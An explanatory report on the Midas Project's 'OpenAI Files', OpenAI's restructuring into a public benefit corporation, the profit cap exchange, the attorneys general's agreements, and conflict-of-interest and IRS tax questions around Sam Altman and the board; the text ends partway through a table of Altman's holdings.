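# The OpenAI Files and watchdog complaints about OpenAI's governance during its restructuring

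## What the OpenAI Files are and what they responded to

*The OpenAI Files* is a report by two American nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, on how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, governs itself. They published it as a website on 18 June 2025, while two state attorneys general were deciding whether to let OpenAI change its legal form. The watchdogs wanted the change stopped or revised. Most of the material they collected was already public.

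### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit's articles of incorporation contrast this purpose with "the private gain of any person". Critics of the restructuring quoted that line to the attorneys general in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* of April 2025.

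To raise the money that large models required, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board. The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company, meaning that investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. A hundredfold return is so large that the cap would limit payouts only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, which is the case it was written for.

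In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within about a week, after a staff revolt, but investors had seen that the board could remove him. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024, the terms provided that the money would become debt unless the company converted to a more ordinary for-profit form. A later round led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, required OpenAI to finish restructuring by the end of 2025, as Axios reported in *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

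Under the plan OpenAI published on 27 December 2024, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. But Delaware law allows a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit picked the directors, as Tech Policy Press pointed out in *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*. Under the December plan, the PBC would also run the business by itself, while the nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

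On 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, announced that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the company. OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, including the PBC and its ordinary shares. Not For Private Gain, in a follow-up to its April letter, reviewed each of the old safeguards and found that the revised plan kept few of them. Under the 2019 structure, profit ranked below the charitable purpose, and the attorneys general could enforce the leadership's duty to that purpose. The follow-up listed both safeguards as "no by default" under the revised plan, meaning they would apply only if OpenAI chose to write them into the new company's charter. The removal of the profit caps, which had been a rumor in April, was explicit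 in May.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, under conditions it had agreed to in the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). The restructuring removed the profit caps, and Microsoft, the venture capital firms, the employees and the nonprofit now hold regular equity, as Transformer explained in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

### Who supervises a charity

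Shareholders can sue when a company's directors misbehave, but OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity and has no shareholders. Its beneficiaries are formally everyone, and members of the public have no general right to take it to court. Under American law, public officials are responsible for holding its directors to account instead.

Each state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who supervises charities on the public's behalf. The attorney general can investigate a charity, sue directors who stray from its purpose and ask a court to stop a transaction. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Either could have blocked the restructuring, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. They enforce the charity's stated purpose, which Chan Loui, a specialist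 in nonprofit law, calls "a binding commitment made to the public".

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, has a narrower role. It grants the charity's tax exemption and receives its annual return (Form 990), but does not approve or veto a restructuring. Directors of a tax-exempt charity may not take a share of its earnings, and the IRS can tax insiders who take too much out of the charity or, in a serious enough case, withdraw the exemption. Bizz Buzz's *From nonprofit idealism to corporate power* points out that the mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 return, filed in late 2025, no longer mentions safety or being "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors.

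### How the watchdogs made the report

Tyler Johnston, the executive director of the Midas Project, spent about a year collecting public information on OpenAI and about a month turning it into a report, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025). The Midas Project monitors AI companies, and its partner, the Tech Oversight Project, campaigns on large technology companies. The finished site has more than 50 pages and over 10,000 words. It draws on more than 200 sources, according to the Tech Oversight Project's launch press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

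The sources are corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and a lot of journalism. Nolan (2025) noted in her Fortune story, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, that news outlets had already published much of the information over the years.

As a compilation, the OpenAI Files mostly add comparison. In the best example, which needed no new reporting, the front page places two of OpenAI's own announcements side by side. In March 2019 the company wrote that it had designed the capped-profit structure to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it described a structure in which the company balances shareholders, other stakeholders and a public benefit. The second promise is weaker than the first, and readers can see this without having to trust an anonymous insider.

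The front page of the OpenAI Files quotes warnings from three departed leaders: Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder; and Jan Leike, who led the work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). These quotations come from two independent sources, not three. Leike posted his own words on X, while the Murati and Sutskever quotations, both about Altman's fitness to lead the company to AGI, come from one Atlantic article by the journalist Karen Hao. Those two quotations may well be accurate, but including them in a compilation doesn't make them more reliable, and a compilation can make weak evidence look stronger than it is.

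Parts of the site are also the watchdogs' own inference, including the charts of OpenAI's corporate structure and of Altman's personal investments, which The Verge called the nonprofits' "best guess". The site also makes an argument, which is less valuable than the evidence it collects. Johnston told The Verge that the project was "archival" and left readers to draw their own conclusions, but the front page describes the restructuring as the "final unmasking" of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth.

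### The four parts

The watchdogs divided their material into four parts. A list of their main findings, headed *Major Areas of Concern*, soon circulated online.

On restructuring, The OpenAI Files says that OpenAI planned to remove the cap on investors' returns under pressure from those investors, and that the nonprofit's board might keep nominal control without the authority to hold the company to its mission. It also says that OpenAI had quietly changed the cap so that it rose by 20% a year. At that rate, the cap doubles in under four years and is nearly 1,500 times higher after forty. This complicates the watchdogs' case, because on their own evidence the cap they wanted to keep was already much looser than the one OpenAI advertised in 2019.

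The OpenAI Files list accusations against Altman under "CEO integrity." The broadest is that senior employees tried to remove him at each of the three companies he has run: his first startup, Loopt; the startup investor Y Combinator; and OpenAI. The easiest to check concerns OpenAI's agreements that threatened to take away departing employees' vested equity, shares they had already earned, if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about the scheme, but the watchdogs point to documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to carry it out.

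The part on transparency and safety cites the same agreements again, this time as evidence about the company rather than the man. The watchdogs add that OpenAI cut the time and resources for safety testing to meet product deadlines, and that insiders described a culture of recklessness and secrecy.

The last part covers conflicts of interest. OpenAI counts directors as independent if they own no OpenAI equity. The watchdogs object that this test misses directors whose outside investments gain from OpenAI's business, and note that OpenAI had announced no recusals from the restructuring decision.

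### What they proposed

The watchdogs grouped their proposals under three headings. Under "Responsible governance," they ask for structures that manage risk and keep commitments in force. The nonprofit would keep its authority over the company, the mission would come first, and someone would be able to hold OpenAI to its past promises. iAfrica's summary of the demands also includes strong protection for whistleblowers. Under "Ethical leadership," they ask for an unusually high standard for leaders, with vetting for integrity and conflicts of interest, and for a new, independent investigation of Altman. Under "Shared benefits," they ask for binding commitments to spread the gains from AI widely, and above all for the profit caps to stay.

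These proposals differ a lot in how binding they would be. It is much easier to check whether a cap exists than whether standards are "unusually high", and the watchdogs had no power to impose either. In *The OpenAI Files*, an otherwise straightforward digest of the report for the business site Oninvest, Filonov found the proposals fairly obvious and asked whether anybody would force OpenAI to adopt them. In June 2025, only the two attorneys general could realistically have done so.

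### How the press and OpenAI responded

The Verge covered the Files on the day of publication and Fortune two days later, and both described them more than they judged them. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune, so the first round of coverage carried no rebuttal. Companies often decline to answer a critical report point by point, so OpenAI's silence is little evidence for or against the accusations.

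Some coverage overstated what the Files were. The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* (2025) described a site that compiles "internal documents", although Johnston had worked from public information. TAO Daily's headline, *Ex-staff claim profit greed betraying AI safety*, credited former employees with a case that two advocacy groups had put together.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who already followed OpenAI closely, described the Files in *AI #121 Part 2* as mostly a compilation of horrible revelations that were already public. A few details about Altman were new to him but did not substantially change his view. He also reprinted the podcaster Rob Wiblin's list of the report's contents. Wiblin had left out the restructuring because he had already written about it, though he considered it in some ways the bigger issue. In October 2025, Obsolete's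 *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* drew on the Files to examine how independent OpenAI's directors were.

### The disagreement in mid-2025

The watchdogs saw the restructuring as taking something from the public. OpenAI had raised money, hired people and won trust as a charity whose surplus would go to humanity, and now that such a surplus looked possible, it was removing the clause that shared it out. Johnston said in the press release that the nonprofit structure created "a fiduciary duty to humanity", owed to every reader of the report, and that each of them stood to lose a slice of the future. Legally, a reader cannot enforce that duty, but an attorney general can. The economic point is sound, because profits above the cap belonged to the nonprofit under the old structure, while all shareholders would divide them under the new one. The May revision did not reassure the watchdogs, since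 a board can be called the controller and still lack the powers that matter.

In OpenAI's view, the restructuring would make the nonprofit far richer and leave it in control. The company held that its mission required building AGI or helping others to build it safely, and that investors would not supply the enormous sums needed on the 2019 terms. In December it had argued that the for-profit's success would leave the nonprofit "well funded, better sustained, and in a stronger position for the mission", as ITPro reported in *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*. The PBC form also had a precedent in Anthropic, a rival with a reputation for caution. In a letter to California's attorney general on 15 May, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control after consulting civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. It blamed part of the hostility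 on Elon Musk, the co-founder who now runs a competitor, and accused him of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation".

OpenAI and the watchdogs both accepted that the profit caps would be removed and that investors had asked for the change. They disagreed about whether the nonprofit would have real control once the new company had ordinary shareholders, and whether Altman and the directors stood to gain improperly from a decision they were making on a charity's behalf. The accusation of improper gain later reached the IRS. OpenAI also came to question the watchdogs' funding and motives, and went as far as subpoenaing the Midas Project.

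## Whether the nonprofit kept control of OpenAI

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board managed OpenAI's business and did not have to weigh investors' interests. The subsidiary had also agreed by contract to put the mission and the Charter first, as Not For Private Gain explained to the attorneys general. In the ordinary corporate sense, a shareholder controls a company if it picks the directors, but those directors run the business and have duties of their own. OpenAI promised the nonprofit this form of control in May 2025. Its critics asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge of the business itself.

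### What the critics asked for

On 9 April 2025, a coalition around the San Francisco Foundation, including nonprofits, labor leaders and other foundations, sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The petitioners called the 2019 structure "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board clearly controlled the new subsidiary, but they argued that this control had failed when the board tried to use it. In their account, people with a financial interest in OpenAI overturned Altman's firing in November 2023 and demanded that the directors who cared most about the mission resign. The December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's remaining control.

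The coalition wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and move those assets to one or more nonprofits with independent boards. The request was drastic because it would have taken the assets away from OpenAI's board. California regulators had done something similar in the 1990s, when they required nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies to fund independent foundations.

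In an April letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. The group also wanted OpenAI to explain why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. Its best argument was that, under the plan, only shareholders could sue the public benefit corporation's directors for wrongly balancing profit against the public benefit, and shareholders have a reason to sue only when they think the directors have given profit too little weight.

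Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The consumer group argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

OpenAI had already promised nonprofit control when the watchdogs published the Files in June, demanding that the company keep its profit caps and put its mission first. That summer, the Midas Project also organized an open letter to OpenAI, rather than to a regulator, pressing the company for transparency about the restructuring. The letter gathered more than 10,000 signatures.

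No filing to the attorneys general is known to cite the Files. The coalition's petition and Not For Private Gain's first letter both predate them. Two public reports by Not For Private Gain, its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and a September update (2026), do cite the Files in footnotes on directors' outside interests.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's lawyers replied to the coalition on 15 May 2025. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they argued for ordinary shares on the grounds that a charity cannot shape a technology it can't afford to build. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took over 17,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-1 two years earlier. Meta was planning to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and Google $75 billion. OpenAI could not offer investors or staff "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". As a result, many potential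 investors had stayed away, and those who did invest had insisted on a new structure. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI would come from companies with no charitable duty.

This is a serious argument, because controlling a company that had fallen behind its rivals would do little for humanity. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* pointed out that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed, which is evidence against the claim that investors were reluctant. But a round can be oversubscribed even if some investors refuse to join, and the money did come with conditions. The argument is less convincing as a reason to weaken the company's duties to its mission, because a company can issue ordinary shares and still write into its charter that the mission comes first, as Not For Private Gain had proposed that same week.

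The lawyers said that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, that it could remove them at any time and for any reason, and that the company would need its consent to change the mission or sell itself. They acknowledged that the directors would have to balance the mission with shareholders' interests. Obsolete considered this the central issue, because the threat of dismissal does not change directors' duties while they are in office. Legal scholars found no case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its public purpose. SoftBank had made part of its investment depend on the restructuring, and its finance chief told analysts that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed."

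OpenAI's lawyers called it "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but that was the plan when the coalition wrote in April. They had a stronger argument about the health care precedents, which rested on a California statute specific to health facilities. They also pointed out that when the nonprofit transferred assets to the subsidiary in 2019, it received a stake at fair market value, based on an independent valuation.

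They cited Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, to show that a charity can control a business. But the critics were worried about outside shareholders, and Mozilla has none to satisfy because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company.

The lawyers also said that the coalition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors", especially Musk. Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one. Musk making the same argument about directors' duties doesn't weaken it.

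### What the profit cap was worth

Under a cap of 100 times the original investment, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would be worth $3 billion without the cap, the other $2 billion goes to the nonprofit. With ordinary shares, the investor keeps all $3 billion and the nonprofit earns money only on its own shares.

In October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged its right to profits above investors' caps for 26% of the new company. If a company had one investor, capped at $1 billion, that investor would take the first $1 billion and the nonprofit would take everything beyond it. With ordinary shares, the nonprofit would take 26% of the total, whatever the total was.

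| Total value paid out | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | nothing | $130 million |
| $1 billion | nothing | $260 million |
| $1.35 billion | $350 million | $351 million |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $780 million |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion |

The two arrangements are worth the same when the total, V, minus the cap, C, equals 0.26V. This happens at V = C/0.74, or about 1.35 times the cap. Below that point the charity does better with shares, and above it the cap quickly becomes far more valuable. (Reuters reported in 2023 that the nonprofit also had a stake of about 2% under the old structure, which would move the crossing point down slightly.)

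OpenAI has not disclosed C, the total that all its investors and employees could receive under the profit caps. If C were $1 trillion, the caps would be worth more to the nonprofit than its equity stake once OpenAI had paid out about $1.35 trillion over its lifetime. The Midas Project argued that the caps already entitled the nonprofit to the vast majority of OpenAI's cash flows. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thought it "deeply silly" to value the stake from a projection in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion, but he agreed that most of the money OpenAI makes across its possible futures would be profit beyond the first trillion.

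According to Obsolete, Altman appeared to believe that several companies would build AGI and that no single one would earn such profits. If he was right, the nonprofit gave up a claim that would probably never have paid out and got shares it can use now. The watchdogs' own evidence supports his case. If the cap rose by 20% a year, as they reported in the Files, the $1 billion limit in the example would be about $6.2 billion after ten years, and the $3 billion stake would pay the charity nothing.

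The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the value of the company's stock grows at least tenfold within 15 years. This restores some of its claim on the gains if the company is extremely successful, but OpenAI has not said how many shares are involved, so outsiders can't calculate whether the exchange was fair. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed, when its job is to decide whether a model is safe to release.

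### The October 2025 agreements

Bonta and OpenAI signed their agreement on 27 October 2025. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, published matching terms the next day. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the nonprofit Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit. It needs the nonprofit's written approval to change that mission, sell its main assets or create most kinds of rival voting shares.

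On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on these issues. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.

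Within a year, another director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware required two nonprofit-only directors, including Kolter, according to its Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California required "at least one current NFP director" besides him, where "NFP" means the nonprofit. If "current" means in office when the parties signed, a new director would meet Delaware's requirement but not California's, though critics of OpenAI have not read the word that strictly.

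Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions ensuring that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Jennings said she had worked to keep the safety mission first, preserve the nonprofit's control and ensure it was treated fairly in the exchange. The agreed terms compare with the watchdogs' demands in the Files as follows.

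| What the watchdogs asked for | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Keep the profit caps | OpenAI removed them and gave the nonprofit 26% of the shares and a warrant |
| Put the mission first | The mission comes first in safety and security decisions; in others, directors balance it with shareholders' interests |
| Keep the nonprofit's authority over the company | The nonprofit appoints directors and can block releases, but no longer manages the business |
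| Hold OpenAI to its past promises | The PBC publishes the Charter, reports on its mission every year and meets regularly with California's attorney general |
| Protect whistleblowers | No term covers this |
| Vet leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest | The PBC has conflict-of-interest policies and three committees made up only of independent directors |
| Investigate Altman again | No term covers this |

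The watchdogs lost on the caps, their main concern, and got part of what they wanted on control. Nothing shows that the Files caused any of these concessions. OpenAI had offered the nonprofit the power to appoint and remove directors in its May letter, a month before the Files came out. Jennings credited the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her office and Bonta's.

Some of the concessions are also weaker than they look. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed the PBC's adoption of the Charter, but noted that this promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI once OpenAI builds it, a right Altman had described to Congress as one of the safeguards.

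The nonprofit can remove directors, but so can shareholders, by a two-thirds vote and for up to a third of the board in any twelve months. This would be hard to do over the nonprofit's objection, because if it voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of all the other shares would have to support it.

### The first year

The agreements gave the nonprofit real powers, but the argument since has mostly been about how far its board overlaps with the PBC's. In November 2025, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board, where they had to consider shareholders as well as the nonprofit's mission. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, but warned that the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if these directors put the PBC first. In that case, the power would mainly protect the directors from large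 shareholders such as Microsoft. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quoted a more hopeful observer from outside the campaign groups, Bartlett, who expected a "pretty active role" for the safety committee but said that much would depend on who sat on it and how far the boards overlapped.

OpenAI's directors defended the arrangement under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the nonprofit's control works, because delaying products costs the company money. However, the dates and reasons for these interventions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were hard cases.

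Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring when asked about staff for safety research. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may only have meant that the PBC does the technical work, which is true, but he didn't mention that the agreements give the nonprofit final authority over safety.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. The group rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It found possible breaches of three: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most PBC directors be independent. It questioned the directors' independence mainly because some run companies that are OpenAI's customers,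 and it questioned the safety decisions because of the incidents of 2026. It found no public sign that anyone at the nonprofit worked full-time on overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive. A few part-time directors, however loyal to the mission, would struggle to supervise a company with thousands of employees.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second nonprofit-only director on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Two of the nonprofit's eleven directors now sit only on its board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a site published in October 2026, graded OpenAI as having "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The site appears to be the work of EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that grew out of the April 2025 petition. The site refers to a May 2026 letter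 to Bonta as its own, and the Economic Security Project has described a letter from the coalition asking Bonta for an independent valuation and a review of the nonprofit's governance.

The Report Card is right about the numbers, but it dismisses Christiano's appointment too quickly as something closer to a "PR move". His expertise could matter a great deal on the safety committee, where the nonprofit has the most power. On the full board, the nine directors who serve both organizations can outvote him and Kolter on everything, including whom to appoint to the PBC.

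The nonprofit has done very well financially. Its 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and its latest tax filing shows $167 billion in assets. In March 2026, OpenAI raised another $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain estimated that this put the nonprofit's stake between $190 billion and $221 billion, depending on how much the new shares diluted it. The same month, the nonprofit said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.6% of the assets in the filing. A private foundation would have to pay out 5%, but that rule does not apply to a public charity like this one.

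Whether the nonprofit got a fair price is still in dispute. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, wrote for EyesOnOpenAI that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the price was fair. Jennings had, however, hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser to analyze the deal. Her announcement gave no valuation from Moelis, so the public still has no independent figure to check. Aguilar and Bracy also reported that Bonta's office, responding to a records request, had confirmed it was still investigating OpenAI.

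The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors through its Class N stock, and would keep that power even if it sold all its ordinary shares. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Class N rights will survive the sale. Under the California Department of Justice agreement, Bonta must get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to weakening those rights. The nonprofit's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board.

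## Conflicts of interest and the complaint to the IRS

Several directors who vote on the nonprofit's behalf own or run companies that do business with OpenAI. The Midas Project argued in the OpenAI Files, and then in a complaint to the IRS, that these interests had compromised the restructuring and might break the tax rules for charities. Evidence from 2026 shows that Altman's conflicts were larger than the watchdogs knew. But it does not show that OpenAI overpaid anyone, and most of the tax case depends on showing overpayment.

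### The allegations

The OpenAI Files listed Altman's stakes in six companies: the fusion power developer Helion Energy, the anti-aging company Retro Biosciences, Reddit, the payments company Stripe, the chipmaker Rain AI, and the software maker Rewind AI. According to The Verge, the list counted vendor relationships and possible acquisition talks as well as partnerships.

The Midas Project filed a complaint on 10 July 2025 asking the IRS to investigate. It was not a lawsuit, although Singh (2025) called it a suit in *OpenAI Faces IRS Scrutiny Over Sam Altman’s Alleged Tax Law Violations*. The main allegation concerned shares that Altman did not yet have. He was both OpenAI's chief executive and a director of its nonprofit, so he was on both sides of a negotiation that might end with the company giving him equity. At OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion, even a 1% stake would have been worth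 $3 billion.

The complaint also covered three other directors. Bret Taylor co-founded Sierra, a $4.5 billion startup that resells OpenAI's models to businesses. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, an OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, operates data centers, which gain from the demand OpenAI creates.

The Midas Project also objected to the nonprofit's grants, which it said often took the form of API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models). The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* (2025) quotes the group as saying that these credits "effectively subsidize demand for the for-profit and create captive customers". One example was NextGenAI, a $50 million research program for universities and hospitals that, according to Singh, requires recipients to use OpenAI's tools. The group also alleged that OpenAI was about to give up safeguards it had once described to the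 IRS, including the nonprofit's managerial control and the priority of the mission over profit.

Public Citizen (2024) had questioned OpenAI's nonprofit status eighteen months earlier, but it wrote to California's attorney general, not the IRS, and asked him to consider dissolving the nonprofit.

### What the tax rules forbid

A charity's insiders may not take any share of its earnings, however small, a violation tax lawyers call private inurement. For decades the IRS enforced this rule mainly by revoking the charity's tax exemption, which punished the charity for what its insiders had taken.

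The rule on private benefit is broader, because it covers gains to anyone, including people with no influence over the charity. Such gains must be incidental to the charitable work. In *American Campaign Academy* (1989), the Tax Court upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt a school for campaign workers because its training mostly benefited Republican candidates and organizations, even though nobody had taken a share of the school's earnings.

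Section 4958 of the tax code, which Congress added in 1996, taxes the insider instead. It applies to excess benefit transactions, in which a charity gives an insider more than it receives in return. The excess benefit is the difference. Insiders are people who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the five years before the deal. Voting directors, chief executives and their close relatives qualify automatically. A company qualifies if insiders and their relatives together hold more than 35% of its votes.

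Suppose a charity pays $100 million for services worth $80 million, and one of its directors holds 40% of the supplier's shares and votes. The supplier counts as an insider because the director's stake is above the 35% threshold.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Excess benefit | $100 million − $80 million | $20 million |
| Initial tax on the supplier | 25% of $20 million | $5 million |
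| Further tax if the supplier does not repay in time | 200% of $20 million | $40 million |
| Tax on managers who knowingly approved the deal | 10% of $20 million, capped by law | $20,000 |

The supplier must also repay the $20 million with interest. The tax applies to the whole excess, even though the director's 40% share is only $8 million. The managers' tax is trivial at this scale because together they can owe at most $20,000 on one transaction.

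If the services had been worth $100 million, the excess benefit and every tax in the table would be zero, though the director would still own 40% of the supplier. An investigator can use a conflict of interest to decide where to look, but section 4958 also requires an unfair price, which a list of holdings can't establish.

The IRS presumes that the price in a deal between a charity and an insider is fair if directors without a conflict approved the deal beforehand, relied on data about comparable deals and recorded their reasons at the time. The insider may answer the directors' questions but must leave before they debate and vote. The IRS can still overcome the presumption with better evidence on price. A charity can legally skip these steps, but it then loses the presumption.

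### Whether the rules reach OpenAI's business deals

The company, rather than the nonprofit, signs OpenAI's contracts for power, chips and data. Under Treasury regulations, a benefit from an entity that a charity controls counts as a benefit from the charity. For a stock corporation, control means owning more than half the stock, by votes or by value.

The nonprofit's 26% stake fails the test by value but probably passes by voting power, because only the Class N shares carry the right to appoint directors. Courts applying other parts of the tax code have long measured voting power by the ability to elect a board. OpenAI has also repeatedly said that the nonprofit is in control, which would make it awkward to argue the opposite. Still, the regulations do not explain how to count special shares like these, and other shareholders have some power to remove directors.

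Deals from before October 2025 are harder to classify. OpenAI set up its subsidiary in 2019 as a limited partnership, and a charity controls a partnership for this purpose only if it holds more than half of the profits or capital, even if it manages the business. The nonprofit may therefore have had less "control" in this sense before October 2025, although it had more power over the company then. Even without such control, the IRS could try to treat the company as an intermediary that passed the charity's money to an insider.

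Helion itself counts as an insider if insiders together hold more than 35% of its votes. Altman testified in May 2026 that he owned roughly a third of the company (GeekWire, 2026). His stake was worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025, or 31% of the $5.4 billion at which private investors had valued Helion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also disclosed a stake (The American Bazaar, 2026). He sat on the nonprofit's board until November 2023, so he remains within the five-year window until late 2028. Outsiders can't tell whether Helion counts as an insider without knowing the size of Brockman's stake and the voting rights attached to both men's stakes. If it doesn't, the IRS would have to show that a deal benefited Altman personally, which is harder.

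Whether the grants raise a private benefit problem depends largely on who paid for the API credits, which neither Singh nor The Shib Daily reported. If the company donated them, its shareholders bore the cost and the complaint is weak. If the nonprofit bought them, charitable money became company revenue, and the IRS could ask whether the boost to sales was incidental to the research.

A charity can rely on the IRS's original ruling only while the facts stay materially the same, so OpenAI can't defend its new structure just by pointing to an exemption it won under the old one. But the move to a corporation made the exemption easier to defend. Tax law treats a charity in a partnership as carrying on the partnership's business, so the charity needs enough control to keep that business charitable. A charity that owns shares in a separate corporation is usually treated as an investor. The restructuring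 could therefore weaken the protection of the mission while reducing the tax risk.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to the complaint by saying that Altman had no direct equity in the company. It had previously said that it had not decided on equity for its leaders. Altman still held none in May 2026, about seven months after the restructuring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), so the complaint's main prediction had not yet come true.

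OpenAI relies on disclosure and recusal to handle outside investments. Taylor said in 2024 that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments", according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by nhac.vn as *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich*. Fortune (2024) reported that when Taylor launched Sierra that February, he promised to recuse himself wherever its business overlapped with OpenAI's. The investor Reid Hoffman had left the board in 2023 to avoid such conflicts.

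There is a good case for OpenAI's approach. A company that buys power, chips, data and software will often deal with firms that an active startup investor has backed, and directors who know the industry tend to have interests in it. The allegations about the other directors are also weaker as tax claims than they first appear. Sierra and Quora are customers, so they would get an excess benefit only if OpenAI undercharged them. Ogunlesi's data centers gain from AI demand just as other data centers do, and a general rise in demand is not a transaction with an insider.

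Recusal works less well for a decision about the whole company. Taylor can recuse himself when the board discusses a contract with Sierra, but a restructuring affects OpenAI's dealings with all its customers and suppliers. The OpenAI Files had pointed out that OpenAI announced no recusals from the restructuring decision, and the company's general assurances do not address this.

### What the 2026 evidence adds

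On 12 May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. These are the ones with the best-documented figures.

| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | About $1.65 billion | Agreements in 2024 and 2026 on buying future power |
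| Stripe | $633 million | Business deal, terms not public |
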